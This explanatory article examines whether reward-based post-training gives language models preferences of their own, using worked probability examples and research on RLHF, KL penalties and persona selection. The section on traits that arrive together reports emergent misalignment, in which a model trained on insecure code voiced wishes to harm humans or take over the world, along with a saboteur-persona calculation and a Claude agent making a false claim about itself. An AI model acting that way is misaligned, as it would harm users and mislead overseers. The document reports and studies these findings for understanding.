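# Reinforcement learning and the change from text predictor to chooser in language models

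## How a language model is trained, and what it would take to prefer something

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing by many authors, which produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they adjust the base model until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests, usually in part by rewarding replies that people or automatic checks approve. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models. When a user asks one of them what it likes, it often gives an answer, and researchers and philosophers disagree about what that answer reflects. A base model reproduces the preferences of the people whose writing it learned from. The dispute is over whether post-training turns this predictor into something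 that makes choices of its own.

### Predicting text by many authors

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and the training text of a modern model at trillions. Dolma, a public training corpus, holds three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

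During training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. On average, this penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the text. Given enough data, a large enough network and successful optimization, the predictions should therefore approach those frequencies, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) sets out. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

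The frequencies come from people, and people differ. Suppose that only two authors in the training text ever answer the prompt "Tea or coffee?". Author A wrote 60% of the answers and picks tea 90% of the time. Author B wrote the other 40% and picks tea 20% of the time. Nothing in the prompt shows who is writing, so the best prediction averages over both:

P(tea) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The 62% figure for tea combines each author's preferences with uncertainty about which author is writing, and neither author picks tea at that rate. *I Predict Therefore I Am* expresses the general case in the same form, as a sum over hidden causes of the text. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorize, also describes a model's writing style as a mixture with one component per author.

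The mixture shifts as the text grows. If the program draws "tea", the probability that author A is writing rises from 60% to 87% (0.54 divided by 0.62). If the question comes up again in the same document and each author answers independently each time, the probability of tea is 81%, compared with 31% if the first answer had been coffee. So a pure predictor looks fairly consistent within one conversation and much less so across conversations, and the only preferences involved are the authors'.

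Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, ran a small test of whether real networks keep track of authors like this. The training text was an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each by a single author of one of three types. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. No article carried a label for its author. Of the articles the network wrote after training, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for the first type, the network produced propositions of that type 89% of the time.

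This was a small network in a toy world, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors less cleanly. The result still shows that next-token training alone can produce a usable internal record of who is supposed to be writing. Andreas also concludes from it that beliefs belong to the authors the network models, and that there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to have any.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a similar case in a game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. No object was fixed at the start, and each answer narrowed the set of candidates. Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in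 the same way. In the tea example, the model has not settled on A or B before the first token.

### From base model to assistant

A base model makes an awkward assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies with two sentences about Bush and stops. Developers turn a base model into an assistant with a handful of methods, which differ in their training signal and in who wrote the text the model trains on.

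| Method | Signal | Does the model train on its own outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The next token of an example reply | No |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | A score from a reward model | Yes |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of replies, one marked as better | Not in the basic form, where the pairs are fixed in advance |
| RL with verifiable rewards | The result of an automatic check | Yes |

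SFT continues next-token prediction training on replies that the developers chose. If every example answers "Tea or coffee?" with tea, the probability of tea rises from 0.62 toward 1. Both probabilities reflect the text the model was trained on. After SFT, the model is still a predictor, but it predicts a narrower body of text.

RLHF first requires a reward model. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a separate network to give each reply a score, r, such that the chance of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If raters prefer the tea reply to the coffee reply in three comparisons out of four, the tea reply's score ends up about 1.1 higher. Like the language model, the reward model is a predictor, but it predicts which reply raters will prefer.

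Now the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert stresses two differences from SFT. The feedback applies to a whole reply instead of to each token, and it indicates which replies are better or worse without supplying one to copy. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, however, and a model that chases it without limit can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. In the version that Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, use, training maximizes

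E[r(x, y)/c] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π_ref the model at the start, usually the one produced by SFT. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger c keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. The second term is the KL penalty. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies that the new model gives. In the tea example, moving from 62% tea to 90% gives a penalty of 0.29 bits, and moving to 100% gives 0.69. The distribution that best balances reward against penalty has an exact formula, which is central to the case for the selection view.

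DPO uses the same kind of comparisons but doesn't need a reward model. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, again with the starting model as the reference point. Because the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the model doesn't have to write anything during training. Clay and colleagues cite work by Ren and Sutherland, which found that this kind of training tends to concentrate probability on replies that were already likely under the base model.

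RL with verifiable rewards replaces the raters with a check that a computer can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Clay and colleagues tested a very simple version in which the model earned a reward if its output contained one particular film quote. The base model Qwen2-7B produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time after. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training and still never did after training, because a model that never produces the rewarded output gets no signal to learn from. When the researchers first used SFT to raise Qwen3-8B's rate to 43%, training with the same reward then raised it to 100%.

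How far reinforcement learning can go beyond amplifying what a model already does depends on how finely the reward grades its attempts. On one competition mathematics problem, a different Qwen model improved from 4% correct to 10% when the reward checked only whether its answer was right, but to 92% when it earned partial credit for intermediate steps. According to Clay and colleagues, some of its solutions combined partial steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. These results concern skills and come from a single problem with a custom-built reward, but they rule out the argument that reward can never teach a model anything it did not already do.

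### Forecasts, policies and two measurements

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule for acting that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends "policy" over the more common "agent" because calling a system an agent assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether it is one. Every language model, including a base model, fits the definition of a policy, so calling a model a policy doesn't show whether it has preferences.

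The 62% probability of tea is exactly right as a forecast, and any other number would be worse, but how good it is as a policy depends on the reward. If tea earns slightly more reward than coffee and there is no KL penalty, the best policy is to choose tea every time, however many people in the training text drank coffee. Researchers look for traces of this change from forecast to policy with two measurements in particular.

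Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of −p log₂ p. For the tea model this gives

−0.62 log₂ 0.62 − 0.38 log₂ 0.38 ≈ 0.96 bits

which is close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. A model certain to output tea would have an entropy of zero. Author A alone has 0.47 bits and author B 0.72, so here the mixture is more spread out than either of the people in it.

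Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 24 of 40 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 points and zero, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

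A low calibration error does not require much knowledge. The tea model is perfectly calibrated on its prompt even though it has no information about who is writing. Calibration can also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. They can read it from the model's distribution over tokens or ask the model to write a percentage. If post-training pushed the tea model to answer "tea" 99% of the time, its token probability would be 37 points too high as a forecast of the original authors' answers. Yet the same model might still write 62% when asked what share of those answers were tea.

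### Representing a preference and having one

A novelist who drinks coffee all day writes a character, Ruth, who cannot stand it. To write Ruth well, the novelist has to know what she would order in a café, when she might make an exception and how she would defend herself if someone teased her about it. This knowledge shapes what the novelist writes, but the novelist would still choose coffee over Ruth's usual drink. Ruth's dislike of coffee is a represented preference, which the novelist can describe and imitate as hers without sharing it.

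Base models can clearly represent preferences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and David secretly wants the same job. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to track what each character wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can produce in this way personas, and they compare the model to an author. Post-training makes one persona, the Assistant, the default in conversations with users.

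The comparison with an author breaks down because a language model makes all its choices by producing tokens, including the choice to send an email through a software tool. A novelist also makes choices away from the page, and an observer can compare them with Ruth's. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator behind a model's characters has no preferences of its own, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down." They also admit that once the role-play has real effects, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot."

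Another question is whether a preference would belong to the model or to a character it produces. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about the characters, the view that they have minds that last through a conversation. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats them as fictional and says researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. On the realist account, the Assistant could prefer tea even if the network that produces it has no preferences.

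A preference that is the model's own should at least stay the same when the question is reworded, the options are reordered or the model plays a different character. It should also depend on something inside the network that does more than represent who is supposed to be speaking. Philosophers set further conditions for desire, but disagree about them.

There are three main positions on whether post-trained models have preferences. The creation view holds that reward training gives the model preferences that the base model only represented. Its proponents can cite Butlin (2022), who argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, produces systems with goals. The selection view, which Marks and colleagues develop, holds that post-training selects and refines a persona that the base model could already produce. The deflationary view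 holds that trained choices, however regular, do not yet amount to preferences or desires. Berger and Dung (2026) describe a strict form of this view in *Mask or Mind?*, on which language models only complete statistical patterns and have no mental states.

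## The view that reward creates new preferences

The creation view needs a reason to think that reward can change a network in a way that imitation cannot. Butlin gives a detailed one, based on what makes something an agent. Something with a function can perform it badly, as when a heart pumps badly, whereas a glacier has no function and so cannot carve valleys badly. But having a function is not enough, since nobody considers a heart an agent. Butlin argues that an agent must also have learned in a particular way.

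### Learning from consequences

The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who set three conditions for calling an output an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings food. The link between seeing and pecking grows stronger because the state correlates with red pellets.

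AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions. During training, one pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the training algorithm keeps the weights that lead from this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet only sorts pictures, much as a heart pumps blood. Butlin sees no goal that it pursues, so Dretske's conditions are too broad.

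AlexNet's training supplies the correct label for every picture, and the label AlexNet produces has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a score instead of the correct answer, and its output affects its next input. It can therefore do better by taking an action that earns nothing now but leads somewhere rewarding. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, the method behind a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of

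R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing, taking the coin behind it earns 10, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero and each correction closes the whole gap. On the first visit, the estimate for taking the coin rises to 10. On the second visit, opening the door leads to a situation worth 10, so its own estimate rises to 9. The system now opens the door because of what comes afterwards.

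According to Butlin, an entity is an agent if and only if it learns to produce some of its outputs selectively, and that learning is sensitive to how outputs contribute to success over a whole episode of interaction. On this account, all agents, and only agents, have goals. A system can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind, and Butlin has since set further conditions on desire. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

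Next-token prediction is like AlexNet's training in that a language model's guesses during training don't change what it reads next. If it predicts "coffee" where the author wrote "tea", its next input still contains "tea".

Butlin considers a system that learns by imitation to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The value of the original's actions shaped the examples, but the copy's own learning was never sensitive to that value, so Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The same reasoning suggests that a text predictor does not become an agent just because the people who wrote its training text chose their words for their effects. An awkward consequence of this account is that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they are agents, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Someone who thinks that preferences depend only on what a system is like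 now will therefore reject the account.

### From single replies to long tasks

Whether RLHF meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, it becomes part of the next input and can affect a score that arrives only when the reply is complete. If the whole reply is the output, the model receives one prompt, gives one reply and gets one score, which makes the task a bandit problem. Butlin holds that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next.

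In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue for the bandit reading. They examine group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. At each step, the model's situation is only the prompt and its own earlier tokens, and the algorithm spreads credit evenly over all the tokens of a reply. Samineni and colleagues conclude that writing a reply amounts to making one big choice. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise classes preference-based training as a degenerate decision process.

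Butlin's treatment of another method, Monte Carlo control, favors the token reading. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action over many episodes, without recording which situations the action led to, and Butlin counts this as enough for agency. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, Monte Carlo control also gives every token in a reply equal credit, but over thousands of replies the tokens that tend to lead to good endings still gain. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lecture slides on a 2024 paper by Butlin, the paper counts chatbots trained with RLHF as agents at the level of tokens, while noting that developers train them on single prompts and not on conversations. Any goal that such training produces would extend only to the end of the reply, because raters who score one reply at a time give the model no credit for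 making the user's next message easier to answer.

Multi-turn training removes most of this doubt. *Agent-R1* (2025) describes each round as an observation, an action by the model and an update of the environment. *SAPO* (2026) uses this format for tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the game receives only the command and returns a new situation, and the reward often comes only when the episode ends. Opening a cupboard is rewarded only if it helps the model finish the chore, and the model cannot know what is inside until it looks. A model that learns to open the right cupboards this way meets Butlin's condition whether its actions are taken to be tokens or whole commands.

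### From hedging to deciding

If reward training turns a predictor into a chooser, the change should show up most clearly where researchers know both the correct forecast and the best choice. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built such a case. In their text game, a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest but fails one time in five through bad luck. For 5% of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. The game reports every failure with the same word, "nothing". After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

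0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

or 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer wins whenever the lock has changed, and the key wins 80% of the time when it has not. The hammer is therefore the better bet once the probability of a changed lock passes 44%, which happens at the second failure.

The researchers trained small networks from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. This player hedged in line with its beliefs, so after two failures it chose the hammer 57% of the time. A network that gives the hammer a 57% probability therefore predicts the player perfectly. On a last attempt, however, hedging succeeds only about 47% of the time, compared with 57% for always using the hammer.

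The researchers then trained the networks with GRPO, without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. Some obstacles changed 30% of the time instead of 5%, which made switching worthwhile after a single failure.

| Chance of a changed rule | Failures so far | Ideal belief that it changed | Base model's probability of switching | After reward training | Best policy |
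| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | 100% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | 100% |

The base models forecast almost perfectly, and reward training made them forecast less accurately but earn more reward. Each of the three numbers moved toward the better option. A general taste for switching would have raised all three, and a habit of sticking with the usual tool, which earned most of the rewards, would have lowered all three. On new problems, reward training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible policy.

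This is some of the best evidence for the creation view, because the hedging player wrote every game in these training sets. Each failure multiplies that player's odds of switching by five, so a hedger who switched 10% of the time after one failure would switch 36% of the time after two. The trained models went from 10% to 77%. Nobody in the training data played like that, so reward training cannot have simply picked out one of its authors. However, reward training did work with actions that the base models already took, and a defender of the selection view can use that in reply.

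How often the base model switched from the key to the hammer mattered a great deal. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, because none beats the group's average. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made new training sets in which most games came from a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When these sets showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reward training removed a quarter to a half of the small probability that the base model had given the hammer. The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch predicted success, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1 in 232 level learned to switch, almost exactly as many as the count predicted.

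If the model learned to switch tools on any of the nine test obstacles, it usually learned to do so on all of them. Of 210 runs, 53 produced switching on all nine obstacles and 138 on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reward training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. Reward had apparently strengthened a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

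These networks have at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on this game. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and found that post-training made it switch more after a failure. But that post-training included SFT and DPO, so reward may not be the cause. The model also played too unreliably for the main experiment. The researchers did not examine the internals of the small networks, so it is unclear whether anything in them represents leaving the room as an aim.

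### Whether the model wants the reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, and that this need not make the network want reward. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun, and few of those thoughts are about reward. Turner also imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any interest in button presses.

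Turner counts a system as a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Training on reward does not guarantee this. Suppose a system earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for seeking the goal, seeking red things, and seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other aims.

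This counts against one version of the creation view, but not against its core. Butlin ties a system's goals to the reward it learned from. If Turner is right, that reward explains where the behavior came from but doesn't settle what the system would pursue if doing the task and getting the reward required different actions. Turner's robot still ends up steering toward a world in which the trash is in the can, which it did not do before training, so reward can create a preference for something other than reward. In the chest game, reward always came with leaving the room, so the results fit a preference for either one, or a habit with no further aim.

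Turner points out that some theorems guarantee a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward only by assuming far more exploration than a real system could survive. The networks in the experiment that never learned to use the hammer illustrate this. The 93-point rise is harder to reconcile with Turner's argument, because reward training strengthened an action that the model had not tried in that setting. The obstacles in the game all follow the same pattern, whereas pressing a reward button has much less in common with picking up trash. Still, a model might take an action even if training never reinforced it.

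Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of their environment, and leaves open what happens when training begins with a pretrained language model. That question matters here because Turner thinks a system most easily comes to care about reward if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, and a base model has been trained on a great deal of text about people who do.

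### Imitating one's own successes

The creation view also depends on a firm line between imitation and reinforcement, and the mathematics blurs it. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability p. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts the weights in the direction that raises p fastest:

∇p = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

Failures have R = 0 and drop out, so this is a sum over successful replies. Now suppose that developers collect the model's successful replies and use SFT on them instead. The first step goes in the direction

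E[∇log π(y) | R(y) = 1] = ∇p / p

which is the same direction with a different length. If the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, the imitation gradient is five times as long. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the equality and describes REINFORCE as imitation of one's own successes, with fresh samples after every step.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also be described as a form of reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) derives SFT as reinforcement learning that rewards only exact copies of the demonstration and gives extra weight to copies the model was unlikely to produce. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every demonstrated token counts as equally good.

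Samineni and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can also give similar results in practice. They compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with repeated fine-tuning that made the model's own correct answers more likely and its incorrect ones less likely. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% after GRPO and 91.5% after fine-tuning. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 71% after GRPO and 66% after fine-tuning, but only 54% when fine-tuned on correct answers alone. So if supervised learning cannot produce an agent, it is hard to see how this kind of reinforcement learning could.

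The best reply is that the gradient describes only one step and not where the data comes from. When a model learns to imitate text that people wrote, its outputs don't affect its later training data. In REINFORCE, the model trains on its own outputs, so each update changes what the next batch will contain.

An example from Russo shows how much this repetition matters. Two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a player starts by using them equally. If the player imitates its own wins once, it will use the better machine 50.5% of the time. That number is still a forecast, because it equals the probability that a past win came from the better machine. But each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by 50.5/49.5, and after about 230 rounds the player chooses it 99% of the time.

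The slot machines are a bandit problem, however, so they still fail Butlin's condition, which requires outputs to affect later inputs within an episode. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with both kinds of feedback. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart at the start wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. When asked for a winner's first card, a predictor that has learned from random players gives diamonds a probability of only 1/3, because most random players who open with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. This prediction is accurate for random players, but a player who would go on to choose two more diamonds does better by opening with a diamond.

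If the predictor plays this way and then retrains on its own wins, its play improves. It now always follows an opening diamond with two more, which wins every time, while opening with a heart still wins half the time. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in any finite game of this type if the starting model gives every action some probability. They also trained a small network on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and had it play against random opponents. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games.

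Given this reply, the creation view should attribute the change from forecast to choice to repeated training on the outcomes of the model's own outputs. Many rounds of filtered imitation provide this feedback loop as well as REINFORCE does, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs does not, even though it learns from the same human comparisons as RLHF. If models trained only with SFT or basic DPO have preferences as stable as those of models trained with reinforcement learning, something other than this feedback loop must be producing them.

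## The view that reward selects among authors the model already knew

According to the selection view, a base model can already write as people with stable preferences, and a trained model's preferences come from them. Training that makes one of these people more probable also makes their preferences more probable, whether the training signal is an example, a comparison or a reward. If a chatbot reliably picks tea, then on this view post-training has selected an author who prefers tea, and this did not require feedback from the model's own outputs.

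### From simulators to personas

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay *Simulators*. Safety researchers had spent the previous decade comparing designs for advanced AI: agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, Janus argued that language models are none of these and compared them to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without sharing anyone's aims. On this view, a network trained to predict text supplies the rule for how a text continues, and any goals belong to the characters in the text.

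Janus was writing about models trained only to predict. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same account holds after reward training. Conditioning a distribution means keeping only the cases that meet some requirement and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to 1. A prompt does this directly, since the model's probabilities after "Dear Sir" are those of texts that contain "Dear Sir" at that point. Rewards might impose requirements that are hard to write into a prompt. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned in this way rather than some kind of agent. Hubinger and colleagues hoped the hypothesis was true because they thought predictors would be safer, but they were unsure.

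Marks and colleagues develop the idea most fully in their persona selection model. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about what an AI assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each episode of post-training, a prompt and a reply, then acts as evidence, raising the probability of personas that would have given that reply and lowering that of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant can vary with the conversation. On this view, predicting what a chatbot will do means asking what the Assistant, as the network now represents it, would do.

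Under the persona selection model, post-training can still teach the network new things. No character in the pre-training text knows the format in which Claude calls software tools, so post-training has to teach it. The theory treats this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the format. It can also be true even if the Assistant doesn't explain everything a chatbot does. These allowances make the theory more believable but harder to refute, so much of its support comes from cases where it makes a surprising prediction.

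### Traits that arrive together

People's traits come in clusters, so if post-training selects a persona, training a model on one trait should also bring out others that the developers never trained. Marks and colleagues find this pattern in several experiments by other researchers. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code when given simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behavior emergent misalignment. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that there were 38 American states.

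A small calculation shows why persona selection would have this effect. Suppose the network gives a 95% probability to the Assistant being a competent helper and 5% to its being a saboteur. A helper lets a security hole into 2% of programs, and a saboteur puts one into 80%. After a single insecure program, the probability of a saboteur is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%

and a saboteur probably also has unpleasant views on other subjects. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. A helper and a saboteur would both comply, say 90% of the time, so the program is no evidence either way and the probability of a saboteur stays at 5%.

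Experiments support this second prediction too. In inoculation prompting, researchers train the model on the same insecure code but change the prompts to request it explicitly. The model then no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

Inoculation also has a more mundane explanation. When the prompt is a request for insecure code, the model already gives such code a high probability, so training changes the weights less. A smaller change could spread less to other behavior even in a network that contained nothing like a persona. The bird experiment is harder to explain this way, because the explanation must account for the direction of the spread. Old bird names and a count of 38 states have little in common except that the same kind of person would have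 used both.

Descriptions can also change a model's behavior without any examples of that behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote German, although its training had included no demonstrations. Reinforcement of successful actions cannot explain this, because the model had taken no such actions. Other behavior looks like a leftover from human characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie, a claim its developers would have had no reason to reward.

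These results are good evidence that base models contain clusters of traits and that training can move a model from one cluster to another. But the insecure-code and Pangolin experiments trained models on text supplied by other people or programs. The creation view concerns training on the consequences of a model's own outputs, so its supporters could accept all these results and still hold that reward adds something more.

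### What the KL penalty does to the base model

The selection view also has a mathematical argument that deals with reward directly. It starts from the RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Leaving out the prompt, and writing π₀ for the starting model and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for reply y. With natural logarithms, both terms fit into one sum over replies:

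J(π) = β Σ π(y) log [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The top of the fraction is the old probability times an exponential bonus for reward. These products don't add up to 1, so let Z be their total, and define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training cannot affect the first term. The KL term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best possible policy. It gives each reply a probability proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

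Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. The starting model is the prior, and exp(r/β) stands in for the probability of the evidence. The match is exact if, for example, β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The exponential then turns the reward back into that probability, and π\* is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive. For other rewards, subtracting a constant so that none is above zero lets exp(r/β) be read as a probability and leaves π\* unchanged.

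Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that reward training without the penalty ruins the model as a model of text, and that some methods that aim at a target distribution without using reinforcement learning give comparable results. So RLHF seems to work by matching a distribution rather than by maximizing reward.

This is the best theoretical case for the selection view, but the equation alone is consistent with both views. π\* is the distribution over replies that a predictor would produce after updating on evidence, and also the one a chooser would produce if it valued reward and was penalized for departing from its old habits. Korbak and colleagues also describe the Bayesian account as preliminary, and note that it does not yet explain why reward in real RLHF runs grows roughly in line with the square root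 of the KL divergence.

### The tea example with a reward

In the tea example, author A writes 60% of the answers and picks tea 90% of the time, and author B writes the rest and picks tea 20% of the time. Let tea earn a reward of 1 and coffee 0, and set β to 0.5. The bonus for tea is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and for coffee it is exp(0), or 1. The new probability of tea is

(0.62 × 7.39) / (0.62 × 7.39 + 0.38 × 1) = 92.3%

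A filter would have the same effect. Suppose a program draws 1,000 answers from the base model, 620 of them tea and 380 coffee. It keeps every tea answer and a random 13.5% of the coffee answers, or about 51. Tea then makes up 92.3% of the remaining answers.

The same calculation works for each author separately. Before training, 54% of all answers are tea from author A, 6% are coffee from A, 8% are tea from author B and 32% are coffee from B. Multiplying the tea shares by 7.39 and rescaling to 100% raises A's share of the answers from 60% to 82%, which is selection in the ordinary sense. But it also raises the rate at which each author chooses tea, from 20% to 65% for B and from 90% to 98.5% for A.

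Selection between the two original authors could not have produced the 92.3% rate of tea, because any mixture of A and B picks tea between 20% and 90% of the time. The persona selection model, taken as pure inference about who is speaking, has the same upper limit. Each tea answer in the evidence makes author A more probable, but the predicted rate of tea can never pass 90%. Korbak and colleagues' version has no such limit because it conditions on the answer itself being acceptable, and an acceptable answer from author B is usually tea.

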